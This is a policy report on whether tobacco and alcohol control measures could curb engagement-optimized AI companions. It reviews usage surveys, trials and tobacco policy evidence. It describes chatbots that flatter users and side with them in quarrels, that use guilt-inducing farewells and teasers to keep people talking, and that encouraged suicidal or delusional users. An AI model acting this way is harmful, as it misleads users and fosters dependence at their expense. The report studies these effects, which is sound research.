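# Which policies could curb engagement-optimized AI companions? What tobacco and alcohol control suggest

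## What are engagement-optimized AI companions, and what does tobacco control consist of?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI sell chatbots specifically for these purposes, but many more people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini for them. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every evening is therefore also using an AI companion.

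Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. Companions optimized this way may hold people's attention by flattering them or by encouraging an attachment that does them no good. Researchers are still working out how much harm this causes.

Cigarettes are legal, profitable and hard to give up. Since the 1960s, governments have taxed them more heavily, restricted their advertising, required warnings on the packs and sued the manufacturers, while economists and public health researchers measured how smoking changed. Alcohol policy has a similar record. The question is which types of measures, such as taxes, warning labels or age limits, would still have any effect when the product is a conversation with an AI companion.

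### Who uses AI companions

Estimates run from 4% of a population to more than 70%, mostly because surveyors ask different questions.

The most narrowly worded question gives the lowest figure. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 4% said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. These groups presumably overlap. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and older.

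*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much higher number because it counts anyone who had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes. That was 27% of American adults who use the internet, and many of them had no great attachment to the chatbot. Of these users, 31% considered the chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

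In the UK, too, many more people have tried AI for company or support than use it regularly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that 33% had used AI for company, socializing or emotional support at least once in the previous year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

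The best-known figure for teenagers comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried a companion at least once and over half used one at least a few times a month. But in a Pew survey from the following autumn, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), only 64% of the same age group used chatbots for anything at all, with 16% using them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The two surveys cannot be measuring the same behaviour. As BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok's companions* pointed out, the definition behind the 72% could include ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers use them for personal talk. About a third of Common Sense Media's 1,060 respondents also came from a panel that was not a random sample, according to the method note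 in EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). The same research produced a narrower finding that is easier to believe, that about one teenager in three has used a companion for social interaction or relationships.

Younger children use chatbots too. The most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13, yet Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed.

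The broadest survey is Gallup's, which covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Opinions of the companions varied a lot by country, with almost half of the Australians who had one rating the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a smaller survey in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, which found that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

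So perhaps a quarter to a third of people in these countries, and more of the young, have used a chatbot this way at some point, but far fewer do so regularly. Most of them don't use dedicated companion apps. Among the British users Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots and 5% had used products made for companionship. Even so, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that the English-language companion apps have 68 million monthly users worldwide, about a quarter of whom (over 16 million) use them on a given day.

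### How a chatbot comes to hold attention

Engagement-optimized AI companions run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing, until they can plausibly continue almost any passage. At this stage, the models can write fluently in the many tones people use with each other, but they haven't been trained specifically to please the reader.

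The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, supplies that aim. People read two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot over many rounds towards replies that the second model scores highly. This procedure rewards approval at the moment of reading. If the raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot drifts towards agreement.

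The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when the user is wrong. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, attributes sycophancy to this kind of training and adds that risky features can arise even when the developer didn't intend them. A rule against deliberately addictive design would therefore miss a chatbot whose sycophancy was unintended.

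Training on approval can also favour relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites attachment. Kirk and colleagues define it to include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that this behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

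Their experiment suggests why. Participants talked every weekday for four weeks to one of several versions of the same model, tuned to be more or less relationship-seeking. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions tuned to avoid a relationship. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A company that judges its model on short test conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will keep enjoying relationship-seeking behavior, and will build in more of it than users would later choose.

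The company adds a persona to the trained model. For a dedicated companion, this usually means a name, a face and a written character description that the model receives before each conversation. General-purpose chatbots also have personas, and JCOTS notes that developers across the industry now train for "character", adjusting tone to make the model more appealing. Many products also have memory, which stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them back into later ones, so the chatbot can ask how a job interview went. Kirk and colleagues gave only some participants a model with access to their past chats, and this access had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model.

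The design of the conversation and the app can also encourage use. JCOTS lists replies that end in a follow-up question or a teaser, rewards for logging in on consecutive days, and farewells that make leaving uncomfortable, such as a chatbot telling the user it will miss them. An app can also send a notification that looks like a message from a friend. Social media and mobile games already use most of these techniques, but a companion can also refer to the user's own life when prompting them to come back.

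Companies have a financial reason to keep people coming back, but its strength depends on how they charge. A subscription business earns when the user renews. Because the company pays for the computing behind each reply, a subscriber on a flat fee who talks all night is less profitable than one who talks for ten minutes and keeps paying. The company therefore gains more from users' attachment than from the hours they spend talking. Apps that show advertisements gain from longer conversations, because each extra message is another place to show one. Some apps also sell extras, such as clothes for the character. JCOTS warns that where revenue depends on engagement, companies may put engagement ahead of safety.

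### The tobacco toolkit

The main international list of tobacco measures is the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that WHO's member states adopted in 2003. It has more than 180 parties, but the United States, which signed it, has not ratified it. In 2008 WHO summarized part of the treaty in six measures, called MPOWER: monitor tobacco use and policies, protect people from smoke, offer help to quit, warn about the dangers, enforce bans on advertising and sponsorship, and raise taxes. WHO's list for alcohol, SAFER, covers limits on availability, drink-driving enforcement, screening and treatment, advertising restrictions and higher prices.

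Each lever works through a different mechanism.

| Lever | Mechanism | Article of the convention | MPOWER letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Price: use costs more | 6 | R |
| Bans on advertising and sponsorship | Persuasion: fewer prompts to start or continue | 13 | E |
| Warnings on packs | Information, at the moment of use | 11 | W |
| School lessons and public campaigns | Information, ahead of use | 12 | W |
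| Youth access laws | Access: minors cannot easily buy | 16 | none |
| Smoke-free places | Access: fewer places to use the product | 8 | P |
| Product standards | Product: less harmful or less appealing contents | 9 and 10 | none |
| Lawsuits | Liability: harm costs the maker money | 19 | none |
| Help with quitting | Treatment of existing dependence | 14 | O |

A youth access law forbids selling or supplying a product to people under a set age. A shopkeeper can enforce one by looking at the customer and asking for identification, but a website needs age assurance, which is any method of checking or estimating a user's age online. Methods include asking users to type their birthdate, using software to guess their age from their behaviour, and having them upload a driving licence. A product standard, such as a ban on menthol cigarettes, governs what a product may contain or do, rather than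 how companies sell or describe it. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a ban on telling users that it misses them.

No letter in MPOWER stands for youth access laws, but lawmakers dealing with chatbots have focused heavily on protecting minors. By JCOTS's count, 16 US states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026, and ten of the bills that passed contained specific provisions for minors.

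### How to read the evidence

Studies of these levers come in two main kinds. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to receive a measure or go without it. This makes the groups alike on average, so the measure probably caused any later difference between them. Kirk and colleagues ran a trial of this kind. Their versions of the model ranged in steps from cold to very warm, so they could also measure the dose-response, which is how an effect changes with the amount or strength of exposure.

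Researchers can't randomly assign countries to a cigarette tax, so they study national policies mostly through natural experiments, comparing a place where a law changed with one where it didn't. These experiments show how a real policy affects a whole population over years, but other things change at the same time. If a state raises its tobacco tax in the same year it bans smoking in bars, it is hard to tell which of the two made people quit.

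Most of the tobacco evidence comes from natural experiments and surveys over long periods, while much of the best evidence on chatbots comes from trials lasting minutes or weeks. A trial can show that a design feature changes how people feel about a chatbot, but not how a law against that feature would affect chatbot use across a country.

Researchers sometimes report the effect of a policy as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome with the policy divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of smoking are the share of people who smoke divided by the share who don't, so if 20% of people smoke, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. A policy with an odds ratio of 0.88 lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a share, which is 0.22 / 1.22 = 0.18. Smoking therefore falls from 20% to about 18%, which means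 about a million fewer smokers in a country of 50 million adults.

The same odds ratio produces a smaller proportional reduction when a behaviour is more common. Applying 0.88 to the 72% of American teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey would lower the share only to about 69%.

Price elasticity is the percentage change in consumption for each 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −0.4, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 4%. That drop includes both people who quit and people who buy less.

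Psychologists often report a standardized effect, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. If scores on a loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, a d of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points. Researchers usually call that small. It means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 58% of the other group. An effect applies only to the outcome researchers measured, so a warning with a d of 0.5 on people's intention to cut down may have no effect on how much they use the product.

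Published estimates normally come with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise they are. Over the whole month, Kirk and colleagues found relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging, with an interval from 5.35 to 9.45. If the interval includes 0 for a difference, or 1 for an odds ratio, the data are compatible with no effect.

Researchers sometimes rank policies using a network meta-analysis, a statistical method that pools many studies. If some studies compare taxes with no policy and others compare warnings with no policy, the method can estimate how taxes compare with warnings, even if no study tested both. The estimate is reliable only if the studies are alike in other respects, and a tax study from one country in the 1990s may differ from a warnings study in another country in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove.

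## Do AI companions cause harm, and does more use cause more of it?

In trials lasting up to a month, AI companions made little difference to the average user's mental health. But relationship-seeking chatbots left users more attached. Sycophantic ones made people more certain they were right in a quarrel and slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Heavy users tend to be lonelier than light users, but it is unclear how much of this loneliness the chatbots cause.

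### Relief from loneliness

The case for companions rests mainly on how people feel right after using one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured participants' loneliness before and after a single session in which they talked to a companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person and more than watching videos, and people underestimated how much it would help. A further experiment compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a more basic bot. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

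People who used a companion every day for a week kept getting this relief from loneliness. But De Freitas notes in a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that the relief did not build up from one session to the next. A person could therefore feel better after every conversation and still be as lonely at the end of the month as at the start.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a similar result in a two-week trial. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to a daily task of texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a bot instructed to be a caring friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to the bot than after journaling. But loneliness fell by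 only 2% among those who used the bot, no more than among the journal writers, compared with about 9% among students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it.

The comparison may be a little unfair to chatbots. De Freitas points out that the paired students had already met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student could also become a friend. More isolated people, such as the elderly, may have nobody to text, and Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, said companions could still be valuable for them.

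Results can also depend on what the control group does. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion had better wellbeing at the end than students without one, but another pleasant daily activity might have had the same effect.

### Attachment grows as enjoyment fades

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave the next cigarette without expecting to enjoy it much. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar gap between wanting and liking among users of relationship-seeking chatbots. The chatbots' early appeal had mostly worn off after four weeks.

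Kirk and colleagues could adjust how relationship-seeking the model was, as one adjusts a dose. As a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers used thousands of example prompts to find a change in these numbers, called a steering vector, that makes replies more relationship-seeking. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal, and multiplying it by a fraction weakens the effect. Instructing the model to be warm would be less precise, and a user's messages could override the instruction.

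The researchers applied the vector to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, at five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. Each of the 2,028 people in the month-long trial talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes a day. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Attachment grew while enjoyment fell. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than users of the relationship-avoiding ones, and the gap widened over the month. They also felt better understood, but that feeling faded. By the end, they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that a single conversation did not produce.

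Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so on average participants didn't say goodbye significantly more often to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones.

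Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the displays of emotion may have put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the peak. The peak complicates any rule that would set a maximum dose, since a company could make its chatbot both warmer and less habit-forming by going past it.

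The averages combine users who responded differently. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together, while 23% wanted the chatbot more over time despite liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat the second pattern as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. When the conversations are also about emotional matters, the estimate is one in 11. But the pattern is based only on whether a person's ratings rose or fell over a month, which is far from enough to diagnose addiction.

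Attachment also did not come with any measurable damage to health. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out even a small average effect over that period. They had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection either. Users felt slightly better straight after talking to these versions, but this effect shrank over the month.

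The topic of conversation mattered a little more. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with participants who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was somewhat better off. Emotional conversations may have done no harm but taken up time that people could have spent on something more useful. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation and month-long trials.

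Existing users of companion apps report much stronger attachments than people in trials. In a survey De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users' Reddit posts became sadder. But these users chose a companion, and surveys of active users leave out everyone who got bored and stopped. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) inferred signs of addiction from Reddit posts, which is weaker evidence still because nobody examined the people who wrote them.

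### What sycophancy does to judgment and relationships

Chatbots are less likely than people to point out that the other person in a quarrel had a reason to be upset. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. An earlier version, a 2025 preprint with the same title, includes a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases on average.

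Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see whether this matters. The preprint gives details of two. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit voters. Those who read the sycophantic reply were 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. In the other, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The sycophantic version reduced willingness to make amends by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, and made people a point surer that they were in the right.

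The 10% figure is the better guide to everyday use, because people discussing their own quarrels know things the chatbot doesn't. But it measures only what participants said they would do, and Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone apologized. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% better and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them, so a company that removes sycophancy may lose customers.

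The choice of comparison may also have enlarged these effects. The experiment with imagined conflicts compared flattery with replies that took the other side, so its result combines the effects of being flattered and being corrected. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. In a one-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Flattery alone may therefore distort people's view of a quarrel less than Cheng and colleagues' results suggest.

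In the main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. People in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group used no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They spent just as much time with other people, but were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a standardized effect of 0.20.

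This is probably because the chatbot raised their expectations. A friend who needs things explained twice may seem a little disappointing compared with a chatbot that sympathizes immediately. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing accounted for about 40% of the drop in satisfaction.

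Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. They found no difference in emotional wellbeing between users of the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. The effects were no larger among people with few social ties, which suggests a small harm spread over many users. A shift of this size could still matter across hundreds of millions of people if it lasted, but the trial ended after three weeks, too soon to show whether it would.

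People also seem to choose sycophantic chatbots when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than those who preferred another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

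### Does heavier use do more harm?

Most tobacco policies work by getting people to smoke less, and smoking less reduces the harm. Copying these policies for AI companions makes sense only if less use would leave people better off.

Critics of heavy use most often cite a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot.

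But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and lonely people may have more reason to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably still both talk more and become lonelier. The average participant spent only 5 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

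The randomized part of the trial produced no comparable warning. In the first version of the paper, people assigned to voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, after adjusting for time spent. But voice made people talk for longer, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect. In a later version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

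Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. 404 Media reports that increases in chatbot use predicted slightly more loneliness later, and increases in loneliness predicted slightly more chatbot use. Folk warned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

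Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a group closer to the centre of the policy debate, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those most engaged at the start were not directly worse off at the follow-up. But they tended to stay engaged, and people who were more engaged at the follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The indirect links from early use to later wellbeing, through continued use, were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

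Even these small links may not be caused by the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also didn't return, mainly because they had left the survey platform, and the most intensive users were especially likely to be missing. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they could only use what they knew about the people who left.

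Taking chatbots away from people tests this more directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their emotional state did not improve. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment.

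This study has limitations too. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for the dropouts. The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, who may have been less attached to it than most.

When people stopped using AI, the time they had previously spent with it each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. If each extra minute of use did harm, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer overall did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. On this evidence, a daily time limit might not reduce loneliness much.

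Only about 3% of the conversations participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they weren't using ChatGPT mainly for company, either. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can apparently displace human contact by being useful, without flattery or simulated affection, and a law limited to companion apps would not address this.

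### How the evidence compares with that on smoking in 1964

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. The committee had no randomized trials of smoking and relied heavily on studies that had followed more than a million men in total. In those studies, smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Heavy smokers had at least 20 times the risk of non-smokers. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit.

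A difference this large is hard to attribute to anything but smoking. Some scientists had proposed that a hidden trait, perhaps a gene, made people both smoke and develop cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered that such a trait could fully explain a ninefold difference in risk only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could name a trait like that. By contrast, the links that Zhang and colleagues found among Character.AI users are so small that a modest difference in health or working hours could produce them.

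One advantage of research on chatbots is that experimenters can randomly assign people to use them. Such experiments make it fairly certain that sycophancy changes how people judge a quarrel, at least for a while. But the changes are small, and the outcomes are mostly questionnaire answers, whereas the 1964 committee was dealing with deaths.

There is also no steady dose-response relationship like the one for cigarettes. Attachment peaks at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, and the results on daily use are conflicting. By the standards of the 1964 Surgeon General's report on smoking, the case that AI companions harm the average user is weak.

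The evidence that companions cause harm could become stronger. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so a four-week trial of cigarettes would have found none. If companions slowly change how teenagers learn to handle friendships, a month-long trial of adults would miss that too. This is a reason to run longer studies, particularly of young people, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists.

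### Suicides and other severe cases

Even if the average effect is small, a few people could be seriously harmed. Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of young users, and journalists have described users whose delusions a chatbot encouraged. The trials can't show how often this happens. Even if none of the 2,028 people who used a chatbot for a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to serious harm, the true monthly risk could still be as high as about 1 in 700. Autonomy estimates that companion apps have 68 million monthly users, so a risk that high would mean around 100,000 people seriously harmed each month. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare throughout, which companies may not do.

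Individual cases can't establish the rate either. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 100 million typical users of a chatbot, about 9,000 would therefore die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal person is good evidence that the product behaved dangerously, but it can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

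AI companions may well prevent some suicides. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. This evidence is weak because it relies on users' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done, and people who died could not take part. But if even a fraction of those accounts are right, a policy that drove every lonely person away from chatbots could lead to more suicides.

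Lung cancer is also rare in any single year, and researchers first tied it to smoking by starting with the patients. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. A similar study of chatbots would compare the chat histories of people who died by suicide with those of equally distressed people who survived. Researchers would need to match the groups on distress because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already suicidal. The chatbot companies hold most of these histories, so researchers would need their cooperation or a law that compels it.

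## Which tobacco and alcohol measures worked best?

Taxes have the most consistent record of reducing both smoking and drinking. Smoking bans and public campaigns also reduced smoking, and limits on where and when shops may sell alcohol reduced drinking. Warnings on cigarette packs probably helped smokers quit, but there is little evidence that warnings on bottles changed how much people drink. No single measure short of a ban on sales had a dramatic effect. Smoking or drinking usually fell by between 3% and 16%.

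### The ranking for tobacco

The largest comparison is *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking*, by Akter, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They found 476 studies, published between 1981 and 2023, of how smoking changed after a policy took effect, and could combine 265 of them statistically. The table gives their main odds ratios, with the number of studies that measured each outcome in brackets.

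| Measure | Odds of being a smoker (below 1 is better) | Odds of quitting (above 1 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking bans | 0.81 (24) | no clear effect (8) |
| Public campaigns | 0.85 (16) | 1.08 (20) |
| Taxes | 0.88 (11) | 1.20 (18) |
| Youth access laws | no clear effect (7) | not ranked (1) |
| Bans on flavoured products | no clear effect (4) | 1.80 (2) |
| Warnings on packs | not ranked (1) | 1.79 (6) |
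| Free or cheap nicotine replacement | not ranked (0) | 1.53 (3) |

In a country where 20% of adults smoke, a smoking ban with this average effect would reduce the figure to about 17%, campaigns to 17.5% and a tax rise to 18%. These differences are too small to show which of the three is best. The confidence intervals for smoking bans (0.74 to 0.88) and taxes (0.78 to 0.99) overlap, so taxes could easily be more effective than bans.

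Several measures are missing from the table. Akter and colleagues give no pooled estimate for education, which only 12 of the 476 studies covered, or for general advertising bans or lawsuits. These measures may work well or badly, but we can't rank them from this review.

### Why the order changes with the outcome

The figures for warnings (1.79) and smoking bans (0.81) describe different things, so comparing them directly makes warnings look far more powerful. Suppose 5% of smokers quit in a normal year. An odds ratio of 1.79 would raise that to 8.6%. If 20% of adults smoke, the extra quitters would be only 0.7% of the adult population, whereas the smoking ban in the example above reduced smoking by about 3 percentage points. Warnings could match that reduction if they kept working for several years and the quitters didn't relapse.

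Measures also differ in whom they reach. A warning on a pack mostly reaches people who already smoke, so its effect would most naturally show up in quitting. Only one study in the review measured how warnings affected the share of people who smoke. Its odds ratio was 0.72, lower than the average for any other measure, but Akter and colleagues ranked only measures with at least two studies.

The effect of smoking bans is harder to explain, because they reduced the number of smokers without clearly increasing quitting. They may have discouraged people from starting or relapsing. But the evidence on quitting is inconsistent. Among the studies that Akter and colleagues could not pool, eight of nine reported more quitting after a ban.

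Taxes did best at reducing how much people smoke. They were the only measure for which the pooled studies showed a clear fall in cigarette consumption, and 35 of the 40 tax studies that the team described in words also found a fall. For AI companions, cigarette consumption corresponds to the time people spend talking to them, and smoking prevalence to the share of people who use them. A policy could easily change either measure without changing the other.

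Akter and colleagues give no pooled result for starting to smoke. An older review, *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (Wilson, Avila Tang and colleagues, 2012), graded the evidence on this separately and found moderately strong evidence that taxes and mass media campaigns stop young people from starting. Four studies that followed young people over time found that campaigns cut the odds of starting by 20% to 33%, although a randomized trial found no effect. The two studies of smoking bans had conflicting results, and there were no eligible studies of warnings or advertising bans. These gaps are a problem for anyone regulating a new product, because most of its potential users have not yet started using it.

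People's stated intentions don't reliably predict what they will do. In the 2024 review, campaigns raised the odds of intending to quit by 27% but the odds of quitting by only 8%, while warnings raised the odds of intending to quit by 41% and the odds of quitting by 79%. Different studies measured the two outcomes, so these gaps are rough. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about chatbot experiments that end by asking people about their future use.

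Ranking the measures by their effects on health gives yet another order. *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes* (Akter, Islam and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, reviewed 144 studies of illness and death. Only smoke-free laws had clear benefits, including about 10% lower odds of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. But 126 of the studies were about smoke-free laws and only 14 were about taxes or prices. The tax studies measured such different outcomes that the team couldn't combine them properly, and most of the results they could tabulate were not statistically significant. All eight of the tax studies they described in words reported health improvements. The review therefore doesn't show that taxes fail to improve health.

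Smoke-free laws also protect other people from smoke, whether or not smokers quit. This may be why heart disease fell so soon after the laws took effect. AI companions have no obvious equivalent of second-hand smoke, so a rule about where people may use them would lack this benefit.

### How reliable the ranking is

Of the 476 studies behind the 2024 ranking, 352 were observational, and 207 of those were surveys taken at a single point in time. The other 124 were natural experiments of some kind. Akter and colleagues left out experiments that researchers ran themselves because they wanted to know how public policies perform in practice, and this makes the results more realistic but less certain.

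Researchers and journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Statisticians check for this publication bias by looking at whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, which can happen when small studies that found little go unpublished. Akter and colleagues found signs of it in the studies of quitting, for both campaigns and warnings, so the figure of 1.79 for warnings is probably too high. Wilson and colleagues, who accepted only studies that isolated a single measure, had found two usable studies of warnings and quitting by 2012, and neither showed that warnings worked.

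Some of the effects may not last. Taxes increased quitting mainly in studies that measured the result within 15 months of the change, and smoking bans reduced the number of smokers only in such studies. Smokers may get used to a new price or rule, or the effect may persist but become harder to detect as other things change. Wilson and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which smoking was lower than expected a year after a partial ban but had returned to normal after three years, which fits the first explanation.

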